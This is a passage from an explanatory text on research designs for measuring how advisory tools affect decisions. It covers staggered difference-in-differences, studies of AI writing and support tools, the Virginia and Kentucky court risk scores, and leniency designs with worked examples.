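| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early clinics (tool from month 2) | 20% | 22% | 26% |
| Late clinics (tool from month 3) | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Clinics that never get the tool | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Suppose first that the study covers only the early and late clinics. Between months 1 and 2, the early clinics rise by 2 points and the late clinics do not change, which correctly gives an effect of 2. Between months 2 and 3, the late clinics get the tool and rise by 2. The regression uses the early clinics as the control for this period because they already had the tool. But the early clinics rise by 4 as their effect grows from 2 to 6, so the comparison gives 2 − 4 = −2, although every true effect is positive.

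The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero. This estimate is a weighted sum of the three true effects (2 and 6 in the early clinics, 2 in the late ones), with weights of 1, −½ and ½, so it equals 2 − 3 + 1 = 0. The largest effect gets the negative weight. If that effect had been 8 points, the estimate would have been −1, wrongly implying that the tool reduced referrals. Econometricians call the use of already-treated groups as controls a "forbidden comparison".

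Adding the third group of clinics reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. If the three groups are equally large, the regression estimate is then 2 points, while the true average is 3.3, because the regression gives the 6-point effect no weight.

### The group-time estimator

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of sites that started together and each later date. For the group that started at date *g*, the effect at date *t* is

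ATT(*g*, *t*) is the change in group *g* from *g* − 1 to *t*, minus the change in the comparison group over the same interval.

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. The comparison group contains only sites that never get the tool or have not yet got it by date *t*. In the example, this comparison correctly estimates the early clinics' effect as (22 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 2 in month 2 and (26 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 6 in month 3, and the late clinics' effect as 2 in month 3.

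The researcher chooses how to average these estimates. Weighting by the number of clinics gives 3.3 points. Averaging separately for each month of use gives 2 points in the first month and 6 in the second, but the second figure comes only from the clinics that adopted early. If those clinics adopted first because they had the most to gain, the apparent growth with use may be partly due to differences between clinics.

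The method needs sites without the tool for comparison. If the clinics that never get the tool were left out, every remaining clinic would have it in month 3, and the method could estimate only the first of the three effects. An organisation that wants to measure long-run effects therefore has to delay the rollout at some sites.

In published work, the old regression is wrong less often than the example might suggest. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 specifications from 116 economics papers. Switching to an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's changed the sign of the effect in 14.9% of comparisons, but the sign changed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 3.9%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, did the same for business journals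 and found rates of 25.1% and 10.2%. That sample is much smaller, with 28 papers in this comparison, but it is closer to AI rollouts because its papers often study decisions by a single firm or platform. The newer estimator is also less precise, with standard errors on average 40% larger in Hull's sample and 61% larger in Proserpio's.

### Change.org's writing tool

In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI language model, that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The site tested it on some users from April to September, then launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October. Australia got it only in late December. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses Australia as the control for the eleven weeks between the two launches.

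They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they could not tell who had the tool and the site was still changing its prompts. They therefore compared 65 weeks before the tests with 11 weeks after the launch, covering 279,131 petitions.

| Outcome | Usual level | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level (US school grade) | 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
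| Average similarity between petitions (scale −1 to 1) | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | about 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Access to the tool clearly changed the text of petitions. They became almost 50% longer, and results from a classifier the researchers built to detect the tool's output suggest that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the launch countries during those weeks. Independent raters also judged petitions from people with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive.

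The evidence on support for the petitions is much less certain. Taken at face value, the interval rules out a gain of more than 1.3 percentage points in the share of petitions with a comment. But the study has four countries and only one control, Australia, so anything that raised or lowered the comment rate there during those weeks would look like an effect of the tool in the opposite direction. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, twelve days into the period, which could have affected what people petitioned about and how readily others commented. The referendum couldn't plausibly explain 54 extra words per petition, but it could have moved the comment rate by a few points.

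Corpus and colleagues calculated their standard errors by grouping the data into 18 months, which doesn't account for a disturbance in one country that lasts the whole eleven weeks. They also tried grouping by country, but the usual formulas perform poorly with so few groups. As a check, they combined Australia, New Zealand and India into a synthetic control, a weighted mix of countries chosen to resemble the launch countries before the tool was introduced, and got consistent results. But they had left New Zealand and India out of the main analysis because neither country's trends were similar enough on their own.

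The estimate here also depends on the baseline. After subtracting Australia's change, the comment rate in most weeks after the launch was about 5 points below its level in the week before testing began. Measured against all 65 earlier weeks, the fall is 2.5 points. A one-week baseline is noisy, but using the longer one requires assuming parallel trends over more than a year.

The researchers also followed 4,611 people in the launch countries who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer than the first, compared with 6% or 7% for people whose access did not change. This supports the main finding on length. For those who gained access, the odds of receiving a comment were 25% lower for the second petition than for the first, which Corpus and colleagues take as further evidence that the tool did not help. But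 the odds also fell by 34% among people who had the tool both times, and by about 18% among those who never had it. Because the largest fall was in a group whose access did not change, we can infer little from these figures about the tool's effect on support.

Most of these outcomes describe what people wrote. Writers decide whether to keep the draft, but the study doesn't observe that choice directly. Starting a petition at all is a clearer decision. The number of people who did so had followed different trends in Australia and the launch countries, which ruled out difference-in-differences. A comparison with a forecast from earlier data showed no clear change.

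### Suggested replies for support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025) studied a tool that suggests replies to customer-support agents during chats. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, worked for a large US software company and answered technical questions from small businesses. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool ran on a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models.

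The rollout took place mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Before using the tool, each agent attended a three-hour online session. Only two people could teach it, and the company had bought a limited number of places, so agents had to start at different times. Managers chose who went when, and they tended to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers would not have to wait. Chats went to whichever agent was free, so colleagues with and without the tool dealt with similar problems, which makes their results easier to compare.

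Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool. The agents who got it had resolved about 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for agents who never got it, so managers had favoured stronger agents. A regression that adjusted only for date and location put the effect at 0.47 extra resolutions an hour, or 24%. When they compared each agent with their own past and adjusted for experience, the estimate fell to 0.30, or 15%. The average chat, which had lasted 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems resolved and customers' satisfaction barely changed.

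Several checks support the 15% estimate. Estimators designed for staggered rollouts, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, gave similar results. So did a small randomised pilot, although the researchers had no record of who was in its control group and used all agents without the tool as the comparison. They also used the date the first member of an agent's team started using the tool as an instrument for the agent's own start date. This gave a larger effect of 0.55 resolutions an hour, whereas one would expect a smaller effect if favouring strong agents had inflated the main estimate. The instrument would not remove bias if teams that were already improving also started earlier.

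The effect varied widely with agents' skill. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in speed and a small fall in the quality of their chats.

Resolutions per hour measure productivity, which can rise without any change in decisions if agents give the same answers faster. The study also measures adherence, the share of suggestions that an agent copied or typed in very similar words, which is closer to a measure of decisions. Adherence averaged 38%, with the middle half of the observations between 23% and 50%. Among the third of agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first, it started below 20% and rose by more than half within five months.

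Adherence, however, is an agreement rate, so it also counts replies that agents would have written without the tool. The tool learned from past chats, with extra weight on those of the best agents, and a good agent might well type "Happy to help" without reading the suggestion. Running the tool on chats from before the launch would show how often agents' own replies matched its suggestions.

Agents who followed more suggestions in their first month also gained more. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth of agents with the lowest adherence and by close to 25% among the fifth with the highest. This is what one would expect if following the advice helps, but agents chose how much to follow. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, those who followed it most may have had the most to gain, or may have become more productive for other reasons.

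### Problems specific to AI rollouts

Unlike a drug, an AI system may change during a staggered rollout. If the developer updates the model partway through, an effect that grows over time could come from users' practice or from a better model. These explanations are hard to separate within a group that started on the same date, because length of use and calendar date increase together. One check is to compare groups with different starting dates after the same length of use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this and found similar first-month effects for earlier and later starters, so updates probably mattered little in their study.

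New models may have mattered more at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers, who started using AI coding tools at different times. The number of code changes a developer submitted rose by about 12% at adoption and doubled after roughly nine months of use. Three new models arrived within those months, and the company's logs did not record which one each developer was using, so the data can't show how much of the later growth came from experience and how much from the models. An organisation can avoid this problem by recording the model version with every piece of advice and, where possible, keeping the version fixed until the last group has started. The study again measured output, so it doesn't show whether developers made different choices about what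 to build.

People in the comparison group may use other AI systems. Suppose a referral tool raises referrals by 4 points compared with no AI, but a third of clinicians at the waiting sites start using a public chatbot that has the same effect. Referrals at those sites then rise by 1.3 points, and the estimate drops to 2.7. At Change.org, Corpus and colleagues expected such use to be similar in all countries, and they detected similar levels before the launch. But writers in the launch countries may then have switched from ChatGPT to the built-in tool while Australians kept using ChatGPT. If so, the study measured the effect of adding a tool where chatbots were already available. Change.org needs to know that effect to decide whether to keep the tool, but it is probably smaller than the effect of AI compared with no AI.

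Keen people and sites tend to adopt first. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already submitting nearly two standard deviations more code than other developers. Comparing each developer with their own past removes a constant difference of this kind, but the estimate is still biased if enthusiasts were also improving faster. The comparison also can't show what the tool would do for people who never wanted it.

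Staff usually receive training on the same day as the tool. The 15% effect for support agents therefore combines the tool with a three-hour training session, just as the effect of AI Consult in Kenya included coaching. A session on how to use the software probably does little, but a course that also reviews when to refer patients could change referrals even without the software. Training every site before the first launch would isolate the tool's effect, because the waiting sites would then differ only in lacking the tool.

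### Random order and convenience

How much of this matters depends on why some sites went first. In most rollouts the reason is convenience, and it can be quite arbitrary. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, then halved the target. Headquarters announced the change in a memo, which some branches took as a new rule and others as a guideline. As a result, 19 branches switched at once, some switched later, and 15 kept the old target to the end of the year.

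Lowering the target cut queries by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the decline was in repeated or off-task queries. Sales staff sold 7% more. Trends in the branches were similar before the switch, which supports the comparison, but local offices that act promptly on a memo may also be better run in other ways. Under the higher target, 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work, so counting queries in the usage logs would have greatly overstated how much advice people were seeking.

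In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and a randomly chosen batch of sites gets it at regular intervals until all have it. Early and late sites therefore differ only by chance, so the design justifies assuming parallel trends without an argument that the sites are similar. The analysis still has to compare sites at the same date, because later months include more sites with the tool and may differ from earlier months for other reasons. With only a few sites, chance can also leave large differences between the early and late groups.

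Randomizing the order in which sites start doesn't make the old regression reliable. Hull notes that when treatment is as good as random, the regression's weights are never negative once averaged over all the ways the assignment could have turned out, which rules out a reversed sign. But this assumes that the effect at a given site and date doesn't depend on when the site started. In the example with early and late clinics, the effect depended on how long a clinic had used the tool, so the regression estimate would be zero whichever group was randomly chosen to go first. A stepped-wedge trial of an advisory system therefore needs an estimator that lets the effect vary with length of use. Random order also doesn't protect against model updates or chatbot use at the waiting sites.

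Randomisation is easier to justify when there are too few places for everyone, since somebody has to wait anyway. When Microsoft's Copilot assistant was new, firms could buy only a small number of licences. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, reports on 6,000 workers whose access was assigned at random and kept fixed for six months. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.4 hours a week, and by 3 hours among those who used the tool. The support company could also have randomised in 2020, when its two trainers could teach only a few agents each week. Drawing those agents' names by lot would have filled the same sessions.

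## Courts that introduced risk scores and recommendations

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2002, and Kentucky added recommendations to an existing bail score in 2011. Neither state ran an experiment, but each change started on a fixed date and covered only some cases, so researchers can use difference-in-differences. Both states also gave judges different advice about defendants just above and just below a cut-off, even though those defendants were nearly alike. The tools were simple checklists of points, very different from current AI models, but the judges were deciding real cases.

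### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's guidelines recommend a range for each felony sentence, and a judge who goes outside it must explain why in writing. In the 1990s the state set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to select them. From July 2002, officials calculated the score for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud for whom the guidelines otherwise recommended jail or prison. They added up points for factors such as age, gender, employment and past convictions. If the total fell below a cut-off, the official ticked a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's worksheet. The alternative was usually probation or a shorter jail term.

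Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether the tick affected sentences by using regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just on either side of a cut-off. Some invented figures show how it works:

| Score | Box ticked | Sent to jail or prison |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Yes | 70% |
| 18 | Yes | 71% |
| 19 | Yes | 72% |
| 20 | No | 79% |
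| 21 | No | 80% |
| 22 | No | 81% |

Where the box is ticked, the incarceration rate rises by one percentage point with each point of score. Extending that line to a score of 20 gives 73%, an estimate of the rate at that score if the box had still been ticked. Judges actually incarcerated 79%, so the effect at the cut-off is 6 percentage points. With real data, researchers fit a line or curve to only the cases near the cut-off on each side, then measure the gap between the two at the cut-off.

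The design requires that nothing else affecting the outcome changes abruptly at the cut-off. It would fail, for example, if officials filling in the worksheets lowered the points of defendants they felt sorry for, because the people just below the cut-off would then differ from those just above it.

In Virginia, nonviolent offenders just below the risk-score cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Some of this difference may reflect prosecutors' decisions, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas and the score was available during plea negotiations.

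The 6-point gap measures the effect of one piece of advice compared with another. An unticked box also gave the judge information, so the gap could come from leniency below the cut-off, harshness above it, or both.

### Why the average sentence did not change

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the launch. For nonviolent offenders, the net effect on both incarceration and sentence length was a precisely estimated zero, because lower sentences for people with low scores offset higher sentences for people with high scores.

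Suppose the quarter of defendants with a ticked box become 4.5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and the other three-quarters become 1.5 points more likely. The gap at the cut-off is 6 points, but the average change across all defendants is 0.25 × (−4.5) + 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.

Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust fall in reoffending. They counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, so the measure reflects any crime prevented by incarceration. But even if judges made better choices about whom to incarcerate, the effect might have been too small to detect. In the example, about 1.1% of defendants avoid incarceration and the same number are incarcerated instead. If the first group has a 10% chance of a new conviction and the second has a 20% chance, the overall rate falls by only about 0.1 percentage points. The actual rate among nonviolent offenders was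 12% to 16%. Changes in sentence length would add to the effect, but probably not enough to make it easy to detect.

Judges also considered more than the risk of reoffending. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so it raised the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. After courts introduced the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences rose by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these relative increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who gave a 20-year-old probation against the tool's advice may have predicted the risk accurately but decided that something else mattered more.

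Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations for why reoffending did not fall. The first was that prison might make high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would offset the crimes it prevents while they are inside. Using the cut-off as an instrument for incarceration, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the score might have been a poor predictor. Even a model they built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both it and the official score could sort many defendants by risk. It is unclear how much of that information was new to judges.

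Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. An evaluation covering only the first months could therefore have overstated the lasting effect. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also found no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

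Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300% depending on the score. Offenders just above a cut-off received sentences 34% longer than those just below, but average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

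### Adding a recommendation to a score in Kentucky

A prediction estimates how likely an event is, while a recommendation also depends on how much risk someone considers acceptable. Courts often introduce the two together, which makes their effects hard to separate. In Kentucky, judges had access to the predictions before they received the recommendations.

Judges there made bail decisions by telephone. A pretrial officer described the case, and the judge decided within minutes whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer also calculated a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions and could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). Judges did not hear the number of points.

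On 8 June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) calls this kind of release "lenient bail". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from a recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

The legislature's cut-off was much more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases scored below the cut-off of 14, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32%. The legislature could have preserved existing practice by recommending leniency only for scores below 4.

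Albright studied more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the formula for the score stayed the same. After the law, lenient bail increased by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, in low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones. Lenient bail for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly. But the data cover less than three months before the law, a short time to check whether the groups were already on different trends.

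### Difference-in-discontinuities

Albright also compared cases on either side of the cut-off at 14 points. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. This difference can't all be the effect of the recommendation, because above the cut-off the judge also hears "high" instead of "moderate", and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction jumps from around 40% to 60%. An ordinary regression discontinuity would mix these effects.

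But the label and the jump in felony convictions were already there before June 2011, when there was no recommendation. Difference-in-discontinuities measures the gap in both periods and subtracts the earlier one from the later one:

| Period | Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off | What the gap contains |
|---|---|---|
| After the law | 12.7 points | Recommendation, risk label and past convictions |
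| Before the law | 6.5 points | Risk label and past convictions |
| Difference | 6.2 points | Recommendation |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%. The subtraction is valid if the label and past convictions influenced judges equally in both periods.

That may not be quite true, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. If judges heard it in only a share ω of cases before the law, the earlier gap contains only part of the label's effect. Writing R for the recommendation's effect and L for the label's,

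measured difference = R + (1 − ω) × L.

Albright estimates ω from the other cut-off, between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, so ω is about 7.9/9.9, or 0.8, and R equals 6.2 − 0.2 × L. The label's effect, L, is largest if past convictions account for none of the gap at 14 before the law. In that case, L is 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 percentage points. R therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30% to 40% for cases near the cut-off at 14.

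Earlier drafts gave higher headline figures for the increase. The March 2024 draft (Albright, 2024) reported 50%, and the November draft reported 40%.

Even the latest range does not account for sampling error in ω, which was estimated from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had heard the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about zero.

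A simpler check doesn't depend on ω. When someone faces a misdemeanour charge and has a score of zero, the label "low risk" gives the judge almost no new information. Yet lenient bail in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%, relative to high-risk cases. This is probably the best evidence that the recommendation affected decisions separately from the prediction.

Albright also cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of mistakes in calculating sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentence, although the mistakes contained no information about the defendant.

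### Why a recommendation might change the decision

Selective labels affect judges' incentives as well as researchers' data. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that only lenient mistakes are visible, so leniency exposes a judge to more blame than harshness does. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a visible mistake to whoever made the recommendation, which in Kentucky was the legislature.

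In a simplified version of Albright's model, the judge chooses the option with the lower expected loss. Suppose a defendant given money bail has a 50% chance of staying in jail, and the judge assigns that outcome a loss of 2. Money bail then has an expected loss of 1. If the judge grants lenient bail and the defendant reoffends or misses court, the judge's loss is 5, so lenient bail has the lower expected loss when the risk is below 20%. If a recommendation reduces that loss from 5 to 4, the threshold rises to 25%. The judge now grants lenient bail to defendants with risks between 20% and 25%, although no one's estimate of their risk has changed.

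Kentucky's results suggest that recommendations did more than convey predictions, because the law appears to have affected judges who already knew the risk level. The results don't establish that fear of blame was the reason.

The recommendation may have changed what judges believed about defendants' risk. Judges can't tell from the label "moderate risk" how many such defendants miss court, and they might infer from the legislature's recommendation that the number is small. This explanation is less plausible for the misdemeanour cases with a score of zero, where the effect was just as large in percentage points.

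Effort is another possibility. Explaining a departure from the recommendation takes only a few words, but on a call that lasts a few minutes, even that could encourage a judge to accept it. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes of changing "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover effort as well as blame.

Another possible explanation is that judges did what the legislature asked. Albright quotes a report that New York judges said they released people only because the law forced them to, but that fits obedience as well as a wish to avoid blame. The distinction matters for advisory systems that no legislature backs, such as hospital software. Virginia's tool for sex offenders is better evidence for the blame explanation because it didn't recommend leniency for judges to obey. There were few sex offender cases, however, and the tool may have convinced judges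 that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this last explanation less convincing because the score only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending.

The law, which was about 150 pages long, also made other changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, and Albright excluded those offences. A better test of the blame explanation would compare elected judges about to face voters with judges about to retire.

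### The same recommendation, different effects by race

The racial gap in lenient bail widened in Kentucky, although a uniform recommendation might be expected to narrow it. In a March 2024 draft, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received lenient bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get it. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

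Black defendants had higher scores on average, so a gap of 3.3 points would have appeared across all risk levels even if every judge had followed the law's recommendation exactly. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from judges in different places responding differently. When Albright allowed each judge a separate response to the law, the difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less, with a response about 4 points smaller for every 10-point difference in share. Albright suggests that recommendations may offer less political cover in racially mixed places. But the link with the share of Black defendants was no longer significant once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so some other difference between rural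 and non-rural counties could be the cause.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial gaps statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate relative increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Racial gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the tool, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with the same score.

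### Large effects at a cut-off and small effects overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk tools in criminal courts and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give most weight to the Dane County trial, which they describe as a null result. The null result concerned the judge's errors, but the assessment did bring decisions closer to its recommendations.

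Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found that risk tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37% (an odds ratio of 0.63). They call this a small reduction, although it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, which is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect. The review does not include Albright's study.

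It also points to how often judges override the tools, but an override rate measures influence no better than an agreement rate does. In Kentucky, lenient bail rose from 31% to roughly 46% of low- and moderate-risk cases, so judges were still overriding the recommendation more than half the time, even though it had one of the largest effects in this literature.

Virginia's tool could have a large effect at the cut-off and an average effect of zero because it pushed sentences in both directions. Kentucky's law recommended leniency in 90% of cases and harshness in none, so there was little to cancel out. Its average effect was about 15 percentage points, compared with 6 at the cut-off. Albright estimates that lenient bail rose by 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. The relative increase was larger at 13, nearly 60% compared with 25%,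 because judges had rarely been lenient with those defendants.

An effect at a cut-off is therefore a poor guide to cases far from it. A tick may sway a Virginia judge who is undecided between probation and jail, but the same judge might never consider probation for someone with a very high score. A cut-off comparison also misses any change that affects cases on both sides of the cut-off equally, such as a judge becoming more lenient towards everyone when using the tool.

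Difference-in-differences can cover cases further from the cut-off, as it did in Kentucky, but it requires parallel trends. Moving the cut-off would let researchers measure the effect at a second score. Virginia raised its cut-off by three points in July 2004, but the change affected too few defendants for Stevenson and Doleac to evaluate it.

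## Leniency designs, which use differences between decision-makers

A leniency design compares similar cases that went to different decision-makers, whereas the Virginia and Kentucky studies compared similar defendants whose judges had received different advice. For example, one patient is assigned by chance to a doctor who admits many people to hospital, while another with similar symptoms is assigned to a doctor who sends most people home. Researchers can then use the assigned doctor as an instrument for the decision.

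The standard leniency design estimates how a decision affects an outcome, such as how admission affects survival. It does not by itself estimate how advice affects the decision, but it is still useful for studying advisory systems, partly because it helps with the problem of selective labels.

### An example with two doctors

Suppose an emergency department assigns patients at random to doctor A or doctor B.

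| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 30% | 20% | +10 points |
| Patients who die within 30 days | 4.0% | 4.5% | −0.5 points |

Out of 1,000 patients each, A admits 100 more than B, and 5 fewer of A's patients die. If admission explains the whole difference in deaths, the 100 extra admissions prevented 5 deaths:

effect of admission = difference in death rates ÷ difference in admission rates = −0.5 ÷ 0.10 = −5 percentage points.

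This is the same division used earlier to calculate the effect of reading a tool's advice from the effect of having access to the tool. Here, the assigned doctor takes the place of access.

The 5 points apply only to patients on whom the doctors differ. If A admits everyone B would admit, then out of 1,000 patients, both doctors would admit the same 200 and send the same 700 home. The example doesn't show how admission affects those 900. Comparing all admitted patients with all the others would be worse, because doctors admit the sickest people, so admission would appear to increase deaths.

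### The three assumptions

The calculation requires *random assignment* of patients to doctors. If B works more nights and sicker patients come at night, B's patients will die more often whatever B decides. If this accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 points, the true effect of admission is −2 points instead of −5. Even a slight difference between the doctors' patients matters, because dividing by 0.10 multiplies it by ten.

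*Exclusion* means that the doctor affects survival only through the decision to admit. It fails if doctor A also orders more tests and finds more blood clots, because the calculation then counts lives saved by the tests as lives saved by admission.

*Monotonicity* means that the doctors differ in one direction only, so A admits everyone B would admit and some others. Suppose instead that A would admit 13% of patients whom B would send home, while B would admit 3% whom A would send home, perhaps because B is better at recognising unusual heart attacks. The admission rates still differ by 10 points. Say admission lowers the risk of death by 2 points for the patients only A would admit and by 10 points for those only B would admit. A's extra admissions lower A's death rate by 0.13 × 2 = 0.26 points, and the patients A wrongly sends home raise it by 0.03 × 10 = 0.30 points, so A's death rate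 is 0.04 points higher than B's. Dividing this by the 0.10 difference in admission rates gives an estimate that admission *raises* the risk of death by 0.4 points, although it lowers the risk for everyone whose admission depends on the doctor.

*Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality* (Coussens and Ly, 2024) shows how hard these assumptions are to judge in a real case. It compared 2,098 doctors in 105 emergency departments for US veterans. Doctors at the 90th percentile of admission rates admitted 56.6% of patients with chest pain, while those at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6%. Patients of the doctors who admitted more were no less likely to die within 30 days or a year.

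These patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, so Coussens and Ly adjusted for the hour, the day, the room, the patient's age and sex, and how urgent the case had seemed on arrival. After these adjustments, patients' earlier illnesses were unrelated to how often their doctor admitted people, which suggests that assignment was close to random.

The exclusion assumption is more doubtful because, for chest pain, doctors at the 90th percentile also ordered more radiology tests (1.20 per visit against 1.04) and more laboratory tests (8.9 against 7.8). But if extra tests save lives, they would make admission look more beneficial than it is, so they can't easily explain why admission showed no benefit.

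Differences in skill could explain this result. Coussens and Ly suggest that doctors who admit fewer patients may be better at telling who is seriously ill. Their patients could then survive just as often with fewer admissions, and the comparison would hide a real benefit of admission. This would violate monotonicity, because doctors who admit fewer patients overall would still admit some whom the more lenient doctors send home.

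Still, many of the extra admissions seem to have been unnecessary. Of the chest-pain patients admitted by doctors at the 90th percentile, 31.0% left within 24 hours, compared with 24.8% at the 10th percentile. Combined with the admission rates, these figures imply that about two in five of the extra admissions lasted less than a day.

### How often monotonicity fails

Researchers often check monotonicity by testing whether doctors who are lenient with one group are also lenient with another. Khidir, McWilliams and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Consistency in Emergency Department Physician Variation in Propensity for Admission*, found a correlation of 0.99 between doctors' tendencies to admit men and women, and 0.98 between Black and non-Hispanic White patients. These correlations are reassuring about bias between those groups, but two doctors could admit the same share of men and still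 choose different men. Doctors' leniency seems to vary more with the kind of complaint. Coussens and Ly found a correlation of 0.73 between doctors' admission rates for chest pain and for shortness of breath, although noise in the rates probably lowers this figure somewhat.

Checking monotonicity directly requires two people to decide the same case. This happens in courts where several judges vote on each case. Henrik Sigstad used over 2,900 such cases from five courts, including the US Supreme Court and São Paulo's appeal court, and found that judges often violate monotonicity but that the resulting bias is small. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) calls the study a "green light" for leniency designs. That slightly overstates the support, because judges on a panel hear the same arguments and can talk to each other, so they may agree more than judges who work alone.

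With many decision-makers, a weaker condition is enough. Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, proposed one, now called average monotonicity. For each patient, the doctors who would admit must be more lenient on average than the doctors who would not, so a few exceptions don't invalidate the design. But Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, shows in theory that judges who weigh evidence by Bayes' rule violate even this condition if the signals they receive are symmetric and they start without a strong presumption either way. These are ordinary assumptions about judges, but the panel cases are better evidence of how much such violations distort estimates in practice.

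### Measuring leniency when there are many doctors

Real studies often have hundreds of decision-makers, some with only a few cases. The way researchers measure leniency can then bias the result.

If a doctor has seen ten patients, admitting one more of them raises the doctor's measured admission rate by 10 percentage points. A very ill patient is likely to be admitted, which makes the doctor look more lenient. Measured leniency is therefore correlated with illness even though patients were assigned to doctors at random. If every doctor had just one patient, measured leniency would equal the admission decision, and the leniency design would become the naive comparison of admitted patients with everyone else. This problem is called many-instrument bias because each doctor counts as a separate instrument.

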